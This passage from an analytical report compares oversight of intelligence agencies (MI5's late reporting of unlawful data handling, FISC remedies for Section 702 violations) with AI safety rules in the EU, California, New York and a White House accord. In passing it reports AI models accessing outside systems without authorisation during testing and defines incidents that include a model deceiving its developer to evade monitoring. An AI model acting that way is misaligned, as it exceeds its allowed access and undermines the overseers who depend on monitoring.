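| April to July 2018 | A paper described MI5 as unable to report confidently on its legal compliance | MI5 wrote to the Home Office that it would be ready to "operate in full compliance" with a new surveillance law |
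| October 2018 | The executive board learned that the system was not handling data lawfully | MI5 told the Home Office that it no longer needed to brief the commissioner, because the risk had fallen from red to amber |
| November 2018 | The board already had a paper warning that the commissioner might refuse further warrants | MI5 told the Home Office that there was no need to brief the Home Secretary |
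| January 2019 | On the 24th, a board committee decided to tell the commissioner | On the 31st, MI5 wrote to him that putting the new law into practice had "gone well so far" |

MI5 briefed the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, Sir Adrian Fulford, on 27 February 2019. How late this was depends on when MI5 discovered the problem, and accounts differ. MI5 told Fulford that it had not understood the issues well enough until late 2018, which would mean a lag of about four months. Fulford thought MI5's board had a clear view by January 2018. In court MI5 accepted that it should have reported in 2016, and the Tribunal found serious failings from late 2014, more than four years before the briefing. The campaign groups argued for an earlier date, but the Tribunal was satisfied that MI5 had reported its earlier errors properly.

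The Tribunal found no evidence that anyone at MI5 had tried to hide information. Sir Martin Donnelly, a former senior civil servant who reviewed the affair for the Home Secretary, had reached the same view after interviewing officials. The Tribunal called the delay a "serious misjudgement". That description is too mild for the assurances of October and November 2018, which contradicted papers that MI5's leaders had received within the previous two months.

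The Home Office had warnings too. Its quarterly notes to the Home Secretary mentioned the red risk from December 2016, but officials did not find out which legal duties MI5 might be breaking. They arranged a special meeting in February 2017, but Henry Hirsch, the responsible official, could not attend, and nobody took minutes. Officials planned to advise ministers afterwards, but the terrorist attack on Westminster Bridge that March intervened. Hirsch testified that he thought the entry meant MI5 might break the law in future, not that it was already doing so. The Tribunal ruled that it was irrational for the Home Secretary not to inquire further.

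MI5's vocabulary contributed to this confusion. MI5 described its failure to follow the law as a "compliance risk", and managers can monitor a risk, reduce it or decide to live with it. In autumn 2018 MI5's management board discussed whether it could accept more risk in this area, a proposal the Tribunal found "extraordinary". The Tribunal cited a Canadian judge who had criticised his country's intelligence service in 2020 for labelling plainly illegal activity a "high legal risk" and then weighing it against the benefits.

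The same vocabulary could postpone a deadline. Under a British code of practice from March 2018, an agency has ten working days to report an error after its internal processes have established that the error occurred. If managers go on calling the error a risk, the ten days may never begin. To prevent this, the code requires agencies to investigate possible errors quickly and to tell the commissioner when they first suspected an error, which lets him see how long they waited.

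### After MI5 told the commissioner

The commissioner's office, IPCO, had inspected MI5 during 2018 and concluded that MI5 generally used its powers lawfully. Its inspectors spent more time than in earlier years on demonstrations of MI5's computer systems but still did not learn of the problem. IPCO had to publish those findings with a warning that it had reached them before MI5 told it of serious risks. After MI5 disclosed the risks, inspectors and technical experts visited for five days in March 2019 and found problems with access, copying and deletion.

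Fulford ruled on 5 April that MI5 had undoubtedly handled data unlawfully. IPCO's *Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Annual Report 2019* quotes his conclusion that MI5's assurances to ministers and judges "should never have been made". He accepted that MI5's emergency changes would let it handle new material lawfully for the time being, but warned that judges would probably refuse warrants unless MI5 could keep showing this. Inspectors returned three times and spent a total of 48 days at MI5. That October the commissioner declared the system "fit for purpose", according to IPCO's *Compliance inspections of MI5 complete* (2019). The emergency changes had taken 37 days from the first briefing, and the fuller repair about eight months.

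The Tribunal held that ministers had issued unlawful warrants from late 2014 until 5 April 2019. It also held that MI5 must disclose serious, long-standing breaches when it asks for a warrant, because the people affected may never find out and cannot object. MI5 had argued that the strict rules for police search warrants did not apply to it. The judges also found that MI5 had breached its duty of candour to the Tribunal in an earlier case by not disclosing a failure in its use of bulk communications data.

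But the Tribunal did not cancel the warrants or order MI5 to destroy the data. It reasoned that MI5 had been entitled to collect the material and had kept only a small proportion of it too long, that there was no evidence of harm to any individual, and that deleting the data wholesale would damage national security. It awarded no compensation and blamed no individual, describing a "widespread corporate failure".

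Liberty's *Mass surveillance and Snoopers' Charter* argues that safeguards are clearly inadequate if an agency can knowingly breach them for years without detection. The Tribunal instead thought that the law was adequate but MI5 had failed to obey it, and that Fulford's vigorous response showed the system could work. His response is good evidence that a commissioner can force an agency to fix a problem once he knows about it, but we can't infer from it that he would have found this one, and his inspectors' experience in 2018 suggests that he might not have.

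### What reporting costs

MI5's papers show that officials weighed the consequences of telling the commissioner. In October 2018 they warned that he might refuse warrants, but also suggested briefing him before he found out. In December the director for information policy gave the board the case for reporting quickly. If the commissioner or the Tribunal discovered the problem first, they would see a "significant breach of trust", and MI5 could expect public criticism and calls to limit its powers. The board committee agreed to report about a month later.

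This argument depends on the chance that somebody else will find the violation. If officials put that chance at one in ten and care only about harm to their organisation, silence is the worse choice only when being caught later would do more than ten times as much harm as reporting now. An overseer with the power to stop a programme can make the harm from being caught very large. Independent audits raise the chance of discovery, so they can encourage honest reporting even when they do not find the violation themselves.

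Judged only by their outcomes, these cases show no obvious reward for reporting violations early, though the comparison is loose because the legal problems were different. After NSA lawyers reported in 2009 that the agency had collected unauthorised internet data, the programme lapsed and did not restart until the next year. The government's letter about bundled messages led to a ruling that part of its procedures was unconstitutional. MI5 waited much longer to report, and it kept its data and its warrants.

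Individuals rarely faced serious penalties for the violations themselves. The FBI, for example, found negligence in only six of more than 800 cases about improper searches. One reason for restraint is that employees who expect punishment for every honest mistake will be tempted to conceal them. That reason is weaker for senior officials who know of a serious problem and decide not to tell the overseer. An agency could be lenient about a typing error and still punish someone for withholding a report about it.

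### The case for self-reporting

Much of the public record exists because agencies and NSD told the court about failures it did not know of. Few outsiders could have discovered that the NSA's cable equipment collected whole bundles of messages, or that the FBI's filter ran new searches. NSD reported the alert list within six days of learning about it, even though the news embarrassed the government and contradicted years of its filings. In March 2025 the FISC wrote that it considered the agencies' recent efforts to correct violations reasonable in most respects. IPCO said MI5's "candid and open approach" during the 2019 inspections gave it confidence in the repair.

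The volume of records also suggests that much reporting happens out of public view. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, sued for records about the FBI's Section 702 violations between June 2023 and August 2024. *FISA Section 702 Noncompliance Records* (Eddington, 2026) reports that the government told the court there might be 39,650 pages. That is not a count of violations, and some pages may be duplicates. The FBI planned to release the first 128 pages in August 2026, and at 128 pages a month, releasing them all would take almost 26 years. Like the FISC's withheld opinion of March 2026, these records show that reporting something to an overseer does not make it public.

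The weakness in this defence is that nobody can count the violations that agencies never reported. Even the MI5 case became known because MI5 eventually disclosed it. In a later British case, the contrary evidence came from someone outside the agency. MI5 gave sworn evidence that it had neither confirmed nor denied to a BBC journalist, Daniel De Simone, that a violent man known in court as X was its informant. In fact, an MI5 officer had told De Simone in 2020 that X was an informant. The High Court said in July 2025 that it learned the truth only because De Simone produced notes and recordings of the conversations.

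By then MI5 had relied on the false evidence in three sets of proceedings. It had first given that evidence after the 2019 inspections, in which IPCO had praised MI5's openness. The judges had the impression that the facts had to be "extracted from, not volunteered by, MI5", according to the BBC's *Judges order 'robust' inquiry into MI5 false evidence*. MI5 apologised to X's former partner and paid her compensation, as ABC News' *UK intelligence watchdog raps MI5 for lying to courts* reported. The official investigation found "serious and systemic failures" in MI5's conduct, according to IPCO's *Investigatory Powers Commissioner publishes report into Agent X Investigation* (2026).

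## What was changed after violations, and whether the changes held

Reporting a violation to an overseer does not prevent the next one. American agencies, judges and lawmakers have tried eight main kinds of remedy, often several at once.

| Remedy | Where they used it | Whether the fault, or a close relative, came back |
|---|---|---|
| Training | NSA phone analysts, 2008; all FBI users of Section 702 data, yearly from 2022 | Yes, within months at the NSA; less often at the FBI |
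| Written reasons | FBI searches for Americans, from 2019 | Yes, until the FBI required the reason before the search in 2023; rarely since |
| Changed software defaults | NSA phone records, 2008; FBI searches, 2021 | Yes at the NSA; rarely at the FBI |
| Approval beforehand | Judges for NSA phone numbers, 2009; FBI lawyers for batch searches, from 2021 | Other violations continued at the NSA; rarely at the FBI |
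| Full audit | FBI searches for Americans, from 2024 | Less often, but the audit could not cover the participants filter |
| Deletion of data | NSA upstream messages, 2012; NSA phone records, 2018 | Yes, the NSA received more unauthorised phone records later in 2018 |
| Suspension | NSA alert list, 2009; FBI participants filter, 2025 | Yes, a similar tool came to light each time (in the FBI's case, according to press reports) |
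| Ending the activity | Bulk internet records, 2011; "about" collection, 2017 | No |

### Which remedies had an effect

Violations may fall after a reform for some other reason. FBI staff ran far fewer searches for Americans after 2021, for example, which would have reduced the number of violations even if nobody had become more careful. The evidence that a reform worked is stronger if it removed the cause of the violations, as the FBI's new default did for accidental searches, or if violations stay rare when activity increases again.

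There is some evidence that requiring lawyers to approve FBI batch searches kept working as use grew. The early figures were ambiguous because use was falling. Approved batch jobs fell from 53 in the autumn of 2022 to 11 in the summer of 2023, according to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's March 2025 opinion. Batch jobs almost ceased for a while after the FBI extended the requirement to every batch in September 2023, which left few opportunities for violations. Staff then ran 3,486 queries in batches in the year to November 2025, up from 673 the year before, according to the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, and violations stayed rare. Part of the increase came from searches for material that the government had to disclose to defendants, and these may be easier to justify than other searches.

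The evidence for training is weaker. Until 2022 the FBI retrained staff only when the procedures changed or after a violation, and NSD's trainers reached each field office about once every three years. Yearly courses began in 2022, and the FBI later added a test to each part. Even so, one analyst's misunderstanding of the rules caused most of the FBI's search violations between December 2023 and May 2024. In June 2024 the FBI and NSD issued new guidance on recognising which search terms belong to Americans. The government still listed 56 searches for Americans that staff had labelled as foreign in its quarterly report that December. An agency can also fail to provide training at all. The NSA set up a restricted database in 2011 and never trained an analyst to use it.

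Deleting data protects the people whose messages an agency should not have had, but it doesn't fix the cause of the violation. Deletion is also hard, because intelligence reports based on the data may already have gone to other offices. The agencies have to recall those reports and remove the information from every system that has a copy. In February 2025 the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) told the court that it was still looking for systems that might hold recalled information and working out how to reach recipients outside the four main agencies. The court asked for another update by January 2026.

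Ending an activity has the best record, because nobody can break the rules of a programme that no longer runs. The government told the oversight board that it has not resumed "about" collection since 2017. An equipment fault could still bring such messages back by accident, so the court requires quarterly reports on how the government monitors for them in one kind of collection, whose identity is redacted.

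Some violations ended partly because judges loosened the rules, as with the internet records in 2010 and the banned upstream searches in 2017. A falling count of violations can therefore reflect looser rules as well as better behaviour.

### What the court can order

The FISC cannot choose freely among these remedies. It must approve procedures that meet the legal requirements. If procedures fall short, it orders the government to correct the fault within 30 days or go without the collection. This order is the court's only way to refuse approval, so it has no separate power to refuse a programme for good, and the government can usually keep the programme by rewriting its rules. The court can also reject some procedures and approve the rest, and the government can appeal.

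The government may change its procedures at any time, subject to court review, so it often rewrites them while a judge is still considering them. In September 2018, for example, the government narrowed the exemptions from the FBI's search rules, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. The court still ruled against the government the next month.

The court can approve procedures with conditions instead of approving them outright or rejecting them. Most of the conditions in the March 2025 opinion required the government to report something, often by a fixed date. The judge also cancelled any reporting duty from earlier yearly reviews that the opinion did not repeat. A few conditions restricted what agencies could do. For example, the NSA may not give raw upstream internet data to the FBI, the CIA or the National Counterterrorism Center until the government writes new minimization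 procedures and submits them to the court. A reporting condition is a small burden on the agency and lets the activity continue, so it is easy for a judge to impose but may not put much pressure on the agency.

Since April 2024 the court has also had to appoint at least one outside lawyer, called an amicus, in every yearly review. Before that, a judge could choose not to appoint one, as Collyer did in 2017.

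### The drug-trafficking certification

The court has ordered a correction before any collection took place. In April 2024 Congress added the international drug trade to the subjects that count as foreign intelligence. That December the government filed Certification D to use this authority. On 20 February 2025 the court approved the targeting procedures but rejected the querying and minimization procedures of the NSA and the CIA, the two agencies that would use the data.

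The procedures did not state FISA's stricter test for Americans, which requires information to be necessary to protect against the threat, not merely related to it. For instance, a message showing that an American bought cocaine from a target relates to the drug trade but may not be necessary to stop it. The government argued that the procedures already included the test because they referred to FISA's definition of foreign intelligence, and that staff knew the test well. The court wanted the test in writing, with guidance on how to apply it.

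Another gap was in the rules on what the agencies could pass to the police. Before they shared evidence about an American for some drug crimes, a senior official had to find in writing that the evidence involved large quantities or deadlier drugs, and that sharing it was necessary to protect against serious crime. The government had added this safeguard voluntarily, to keep the programme from becoming a tool of ordinary policing. But the safeguard did not apply to international trafficking in the drugs that the certification covered. The government had apparently assumed that evidence of such trafficking would always count as foreign intelligence, but evidence about an American had to meet a stricter test and might fail it. The court suggested requiring the official's finding whichever drug was involved.

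In March the government submitted new procedures. According to the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, the procedures stated the stricter test, explained how to interpret it and required staff to document why they needed to keep or share an American's information. The court approved them on 9 April, 48 days after rejecting the first version.

It also required reports on staff training, quarterly figures on searches and sharing, and random samples of searches for Americans, with the written reasons and the results. The samples could be the most useful of these conditions, because a judge can read the searches and possibly disagree with the government's auditors. An error rate shows only how often the auditors thought a search was improper.

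ODNI (2025) described the ruling as resting on "narrow grounds", which is fair, because the government got the targets and subject matter it wanted and the court objected mainly to missing words. Those words could still matter a great deal to an American who appears in a minor dealer's messages. Collection began only in mid-2025, and in April 2026 the board's staff thought it was too early to judge the effect on privacy.

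This fault was unusually easy to catch. Two amici were helping the court, and a careful reader could find the omission by comparing the procedures with the statute. That comparison would not have revealed that the FBI's participants filter ran new searches, because the problem was in the software. The delay also caused little disruption, since the government only had to start a new programme later than planned.

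### Whether renewal is automatic

Stopping a programme that is already running would be much more disruptive. In 2025, 63 per cent of the articles in the President's Daily Brief, an intelligence summary, contained Section 702 information from the NSA. The CIA's director has credited the programme with supporting 90 per cent of the agency's successful interceptions of synthetic drugs. These are the government's own measures, and they do not show what the agencies could have learned by other means. Still, a judge would hesitate to cut off such a source. No yearly review since 2008 has ended Section 702 surveillance.

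Renewal may therefore be automatic, and some recent decisions fit that view. In April 2024 the court approved the programme with reporting conditions, although some FBI staff had repeatedly misapplied the search standard, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. Nextgov's *Judge renews procedures for 702 surveillance program that could soon lapse* (2026) reports, citing one of its two unnamed sources, that the judge renewed the programme for another year in March 2026 while raising concerns about filtering tools that several agencies used. The three older certifications also lacked the stricter test for Americans, but the court did not require the government to add it. It said only that the government could do so, and that consistent rules might simplify training. Although the court had a legal reason to treat the older certifications differently, because it expected them to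 bring in a smaller amount of irrelevant information about Americans, it still required the change only in the programme that had not started.

But the court has also forced changes that the agencies did not want. Its 2011 ruling made the NSA restrict access to bundled messages and delete upstream data sooner. In 2017, while Judge Collyer was withholding approval, the NSA gave up "about" collection, which it had once called irreplaceable. The court's 2018 ruling led the FBI to record its searches for Americans separately from other searches, which the government had argued would hinder investigations.

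In 2022 the court ruled that a company ordered to hand over communications did not have to help with the surveillance, because it was not the kind of provider the law covered. The appeals court agreed in 2023. In April 2024 Congress widened the law's definition of a provider, and the Justice Department promised to apply the new wording only to the type of company in that case. The court's decision shows that it did not approve everything the government asked for, but Congress undid most of the ruling's effect only a year after the appeal.

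The programme's survival has therefore been almost certain, although its terms have been open to change. Judges have never had to choose between accepting a serious fault and losing Section 702, because the government has always eventually offered a change. The previous year's approval has usually stayed in force in the meantime, which makes it easier for a judge to withhold a new one but gives the government less reason to hurry. The banned upstream searches took six months to resolve after the court heard how widespread they were, compared with 48 days for Certification D, which the government could not use until it had fixed the rules. Incentives explain only part of that difference, because databases are harder to fix than wording.

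No judge had ended the law, but Congress let it expire in June 2026. Surveillance continues for now under the court's last approval.

### Supervision during operations in the Netherlands

The FISC can step in between yearly reviews, and wrote in March 2025 that it does not hesitate to order specific remedies. In practice, it has often asked for more reports while the activity continued, as it did with the participants filter. Dutch law now gives an outside body explicit power to stop some operations that are under way.

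Under the Dutch intelligence law of 2017, a minister authorises the use of intrusive powers such as hacking. An independent commission, the TIB, must find the authorisation lawful before the operation begins. A separate committee, the CTIVD, supervises operations while they run and after they end, but under the 2017 law it could generally only recommend changes. The intelligence services complained that foreign state hackers moved from one server to another faster than the services could get new approvals.

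A temporary act, in force since 1 July 2024 and due to last four years, moved some oversight of investigations into countries with offensive cyber programmes from the TIB to the CTIVD. The TIB still reviews the operation at the start. But if the hackers switch to another server or device, the services can follow them without returning to the TIB, and the CTIVD supervises that step. The CTIVD also took over monitoring the technical risks of the services' own hacking, such as damage to someone else's computer. In exchange, it can order the services to stop using a power and destroy the data they obtained. The government can appeal both bodies' decisions to the Council of State, the country's highest administrative court.

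Bert Hubert, the TIB's technical expert, resigned in 2022 over the plan, which would have taken away his task of judging technical risks before an operation began. The plan's main drawback is that a supervisor who checks during an operation may step in only after a computer has failed or the services have copied a stranger's data, harm that a commission checking beforehand could have prevented. The argument for the act is that approval beforehand works badly when nobody can predict which servers an operation will involve.

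A supervisor who can halt one tool also doesn't have to stop a whole programme, which is difficult for the American court. An overseer with that power and willing to use it could have had the FBI's participants filter switched off in August 2024, when NSD's lawyers noticed it, instead of in February 2025. But that power would not have helped anyone notice the filter sooner.

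## AI rules that approve or audit a developer's procedures

The FISC must approve the government's surveillance procedures before agencies can use them. Most AI laws require less. In California and New York, large developers must write, publish and follow their own safety rules, but no official has to approve them. The European Union requires outside approval for some AI systems and lets companies assess the rest themselves. Under the White House accord of September 2026, companies promise to hire auditors to check whether their controls work.

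Approval gives an outsider the power to reject a bad rule before it takes effect. The FISC used that power in 2025 when it found that the drug-trafficking procedures lacked a stricter test for Americans. Someone who finds a similar gap in an AI developer's published rules can criticise it, but the developer doesn't have to fix it.

### Why regulators turn to procedures

*Management-Based Regulation* (2003), by Cary Coglianese and David Lazer, explains when it makes sense for a regulator to require each firm to study its own risks and plan how to control them. The alternatives are to tell firms which equipment or method to use, or to set a result, such as a limit on pollution, and let firms decide how to meet it. American food safety rules are management-based. A seafood processor has to identify the points where its products could become contaminated and decide how to monitor them.

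Coglianese and Lazer argued that the best type of regulation depends on how well the regulator can measure results and how much the firms differ. A limit is simpler if an inspector can measure a factory's emissions, and the regulator can prescribe one method if all the factories are alike. Management-based regulation suits industries where results are hard to measure and firms differ too much for a single method, because each firm knows its own operations better than the regulator does.

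Frontier models, the most advanced AI models, fit this description fairly well. Developers use different methods and change them often. The Californian and New York laws are mainly about "catastrophic risk", meaning a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. Such disasters are so rare that a year without one is little evidence of whether a developer is careful.

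But if results are hard to measure, it is also hard to tell whether the plans work. In 2007 the economist Lori Bennear could test management-based rules on toxic chemicals because American factories already had to report their releases. She found that releases fell by about 30 per cent more in states that required factories to plan how to prevent pollution. Nobody has comparable figures for near-disasters at AI developers.

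Some AI failures are easier to count. If a model gets into another organisation's computers without permission, investigators can usually establish that it happened, provided the developer kept logs. A regulator could prohibit such access directly instead of relying only on the developer's plan for avoiding it.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act of 2024 sets its heaviest requirements for "high-risk" AI systems. These include software for choosing job applicants or assessing people's credit, and safety components in products such as lifts. The supplier must have a quality management system, a set of written procedures for designing and testing the AI system, handling data, managing risks and reporting incidents. Before selling the AI system, the supplier must complete a conformity assessment, a formal check that the AI system and the procedures meet the law's requirements.

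For most stand-alone high-risk systems, the company does this check itself and signs a declaration. Some biometric systems, such as those that identify people by their faces, need an outside assessor unless the company has followed official European standards. For products, the assessment follows existing product law, which often requires an outside assessor too. The EU calls these assessors notified bodies because a national government notifies the European Commission that they are qualified.

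A notified body does much of what the FISC does. It reads the company's procedures and technical documents, can reject them, and must consider significant changes. It can also test the system and visit the company for regular audits, which the court cannot easily do. However, the company chooses and pays its notified body. A certificate can also last four or five years, while a Section 702 approval lasts one year.

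None of this applies to high-risk systems yet. The requirements were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law that took effect six days earlier postponed them, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). They now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products, as Leaseurope (2026), a trade association for leasing companies, explains.

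Separate rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, have applied since August 2025. The strictest rules cover models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. A developer can follow a voluntary code of practice to show that it complies. Under the code's safety chapter, the developer writes a framework that sets out which dangers it will test for, how much risk it will accept and what safeguards it will use. It sends the framework to the AI Office, part of the European Commission, and sends a report on each model before releasing it.

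The Commission has approved the code, but the AI Office does not have to approve each company's framework or model before release. It can ask for documents afterwards, test a model itself or appoint experts to test it. Since August 2026 the Commission has also been able to fine developers, and the amending law expanded the AI Office's enforcement role, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

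Anthropic, Google and OpenAI agreed to the whole code, according to *The Week in AI Governance* on the blog thezvi. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign. A developer that refuses must still comply with the Act and show its compliance in some other way.

### California and New York

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) took effect in January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, and most of its duties fall on developers with yearly revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a framework describing how they approach ten subjects. The subjects include how they decide that a model is capable enough to be dangerous, the use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased models and the risks of using models inside the company.

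The law does not specify what the framework must promise. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, the bill only required developers to explain "whether and how" they manage catastrophic risks. But once a developer publishes its framework, it must comply with it. Skipping a demanding test therefore breaks the law only if the developer promised to run it, which gives companies a reason to make their promises vague.

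A developer can also change its framework without permission, but if the change is material, the developer must publish the new version and the reasons for the change within 30 days. Changes to surveillance procedures, by contrast, need the FISC's review.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The act copies much of California's law, but its final text, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, requires developers to describe "in detail" how they handle the same subjects. It also creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services, which can write further rules.

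Under the New York act, no large developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement, which it renews every two years. This requirement resembles a licence, but the statement contains only the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts, and the office does not have to judge whether the company is safe.

The two states also set different deadlines for reporting a "critical safety incident". California gives developers 15 days from discovery. New York gives them 72 hours from when they know enough to reasonably believe that an incident has happened. That wording makes it harder to put off the deadline by calling an error a risk, as MI5 could. In both states, if someone could soon die or suffer serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority.

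The definition of an incident probably matters more than the 12-day difference. It covers harm from a catastrophic risk, and death or injury after someone steals a model or a developer loses control of one. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, but only outside tests designed to provoke this and only if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk. Under Section 702, by contrast, breaking the approved rules is enough to require a report to the FISC. An AI developer that skips a safety test it promised has violated its framework, but neither state requires it to report this unless a critical safety incident follows.

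This gap has already mattered. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reported that SB 53 did not cover a hack by an OpenAI model. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, called that a mistake.

Both states prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and large developers may not mislead people about whether they follow their frameworks. An exception protects statements that were made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances. The exception is understandable, but many of the false descriptions in the surveillance cases came from officials who believed them. The NSA lawyer who misdescribed the phone alert list had asked colleagues to check his draft. A company in the same position would probably argue that it had been honest and that asking colleagues was a reasonable precaution.

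California bars developers from punishing employees responsible for safety who report a serious danger or a violation to the authorities, and it requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal channel for reports. These protections might have helped at MI5, where staff recorded their doubts for years. The New York act contains no such protections.

Under both laws, the public will get only a yearly summary of the incident reports with the names removed, starting in 2027 in California and 2028 in New York. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) explains that California exempts the full reports from its public records act, though officials may share them with the legislature, the governor and other agencies. The summaries may be less useful than the FISC's redacted opinions, which let readers follow individual violations from year to year.

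Illinois has also passed a law on safety frameworks and incident reporting (AEI, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026). California is considering going further. On 18 September 2026, after several incidents involving rogue AI, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to write new AI safety plans. The order revived parts of a bill he had vetoed two years earlier (LAist, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026). The agencies had to make recommendations on mandatory outside checks, auditors based inside companies and emergency shutdown (Moses, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, 2026). On 18 November the governor's office announced next steps on mandatory standards and oversight.

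Moses also describes two California laws on auditors. One creates a voluntary system of state-approved auditors, and the state must publish its criteria for them by 1 May 2027. Starting in 2029, the other requires AI auditors to register and follow independence rules. Neither law requires a developer to hire an auditor.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six AI companies signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI). Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had earlier disclosed that models reached outside systems during testing. Anthropic alone reported four cases of unauthorised access (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

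The accord asks each company for four layers of protection:

1. Controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and in use.
2. An internal team that checks the controls and makes sure the company fixes any problems.
3. An outside auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls work.
4. A committee of independent board members that receives reports from everyone involved.

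Under the third layer, an auditor assesses whether controls are "operating as intended", according to the wording quoted in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026). The company decides what its controls are intended to do, so an auditor could report that a weak control was working as intended. In the surveillance cases, Justice Department auditors also compared conduct with existing rules, but a court had approved those rules.

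The accord originally had no deadlines. On 3 December the White House announced that each company would form the internal team, hire an auditor and announce how it would introduce the controls by 31 December 2026. The companies also agreed to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post. They will "aim" to hold the board committee's meeting by the same date.

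A company could therefore hire its auditor a month before it has minimum standards for the auditor to check. This might be useful if the auditor helps find gaps early, but an auditor who helps write the standards may later be reluctant to criticise them. The pledges are still voluntary and the auditors have no deadline, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026).

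Auditors themselves have asked for stricter rules. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asked who would audit the auditors and called this a giant loophole in the deal. Patrick Sullivan of the audit firm A-LIGN similarly argued in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) that careful auditors need protection from cheaper, careless competitors. Both firms sell audits and would benefit from rules that favour established firms, but their concern is reasonable because a company that chooses and pays its auditor can look for a lenient one.

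Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves. The accord creates no new legal requirements, though it acknowledges that Congress or regulators might eventually turn its measures into law. Its main advantage over the California and New York laws is that it calls for an outside check on whether controls work. Those laws require developers to explain how they use outside assessors but don't require them to use any.

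### The rules side by side

The table gives the main terms for each set of rules, with Section 702 for comparison. The EU's high-risk rules are due to start in 2027 and 2028.

| Rules | What is approved, and by whom | Deadline for reporting incidents | Who can inspect | What is published | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Section 702 | The FISC approves targeting, minimization and querying procedures each year | Immediately after discovery, under the court's rules | NSD, the Director of National Intelligence's office and inspectors general | Redacted opinions, assessments and statistics | No fine; the court can order a correction or refuse approval |
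| EU, high-risk systems | The company or a notified body approves the system and its quality management | 15 days at most; 10 for a death and 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure | National authorities, and the notified body if there is one | An entry in an EU database for most stand-alone systems | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher |
| EU, models with systemic risk | The Commission approved the code; nobody has to approve each framework | 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm | The AI Office and experts it appoints | Summaries of frameworks and model reports, where needed to manage risk | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher |
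| California's SB 53 | No outside approval | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | No routine inspections | The framework, a report on each model and yearly anonymous summaries of incidents | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | No outside approval | 72 hours; 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | No routine inspections | As in California, plus a list of large developers | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for each later violation |
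| White House accord | No outside approval; each company sets its own minimum standards | None | An auditor the company hires | Plans for introducing the controls | None |

A developer with worldwide revenue of $20 billion could face an EU fine of up to $600 million, compared with up to $1 million for a single violation in California. Several violations could raise the total in California, but the state would have to discover them without routine inspections.

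The FISC can withhold approval that an agency needs, though it cannot fine the agency. None of the American AI rules in the table lets an outside body withhold approval of a developer's framework. The closest equivalent in American law is the rule that companies generally need the regulator's permission to sell a medical device unless its risk is low.

### Medical devices that change after approval

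The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a problem with AI devices similar to the surveillance court's problem with targets. A company that significantly changes an approved device normally has to apply again. AI software can improve every time its maker retrains it on new data, but a separate application for each version would be slow, so companies might keep selling an older, less accurate one.

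The FDA's answer is to approve a plan for future changes along with the device. It proposed the idea in 2019, and in February 2020 it authorised software with such a plan that helps medical staff take ultrasound images of the heart. Congress confirmed the FDA's power to approve these plans in December 2022. The agency calls them predetermined change control plans, and its guidance of December 2024 asks for three parts:

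- **A description of the changes.** The company lists the specific changes it expects to make. They have to keep the device within its approved purpose.
- **A protocol for making them.** The company explains what data it will use, how it will retrain the software, which tests the new version must pass and how it will deliver the update to users.
- **An assessment of their effects.** The company weighs the benefits and risks of each change, and considers how several changes could affect one another.

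If a new version passes the tests, the company can release it without another application. If it fails, the company should keep the old version and record the failure. Changing the plan itself, or making a change it doesn't cover, may require a new application.

The FDA's 2019 paper illustrated the boundary with software that monitors intensive-care patients for signs that they are becoming unstable. The maker could agree in advance to retrain the software to give fewer false alarms without missing more real ones. If the maker later wanted to claim that the software could predict instability before it began, the FDA would have to review the claim, because doctors would be using the software for a new purpose.

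These plans are more specific than most surveillance procedures. The FISC approved rules for searching and deleting data, but not a list of software changes with a test for each. Such a test might have caught the FBI's deletion error, which a software update caused, but probably not the problem with the participants filter, which arose because the rules changed and the software didn't.

The FDA still relies heavily on the manufacturer, which runs the tests, and the agency does not normally see the results before each update. But FDA inspectors can examine the records later, and selling a device with an unauthorised change can be illegal. Manufacturers generally have 30 days to report deaths, serious injuries and dangerous malfunctions. The agency publishes many of these reports in a searchable database that names the manufacturer and the device, so outsiders can look for patterns they could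 not find in California's anonymous summaries.

The method also depends on the device having a narrow purpose. A company can test heart software against images that specialists have already assessed, and the FDA can decide in advance how accurate the software must be. Writing such a list of changes and tests for a general-purpose model would be much harder, because people use one model for thousands of tasks.

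### The pilot that assessed companies

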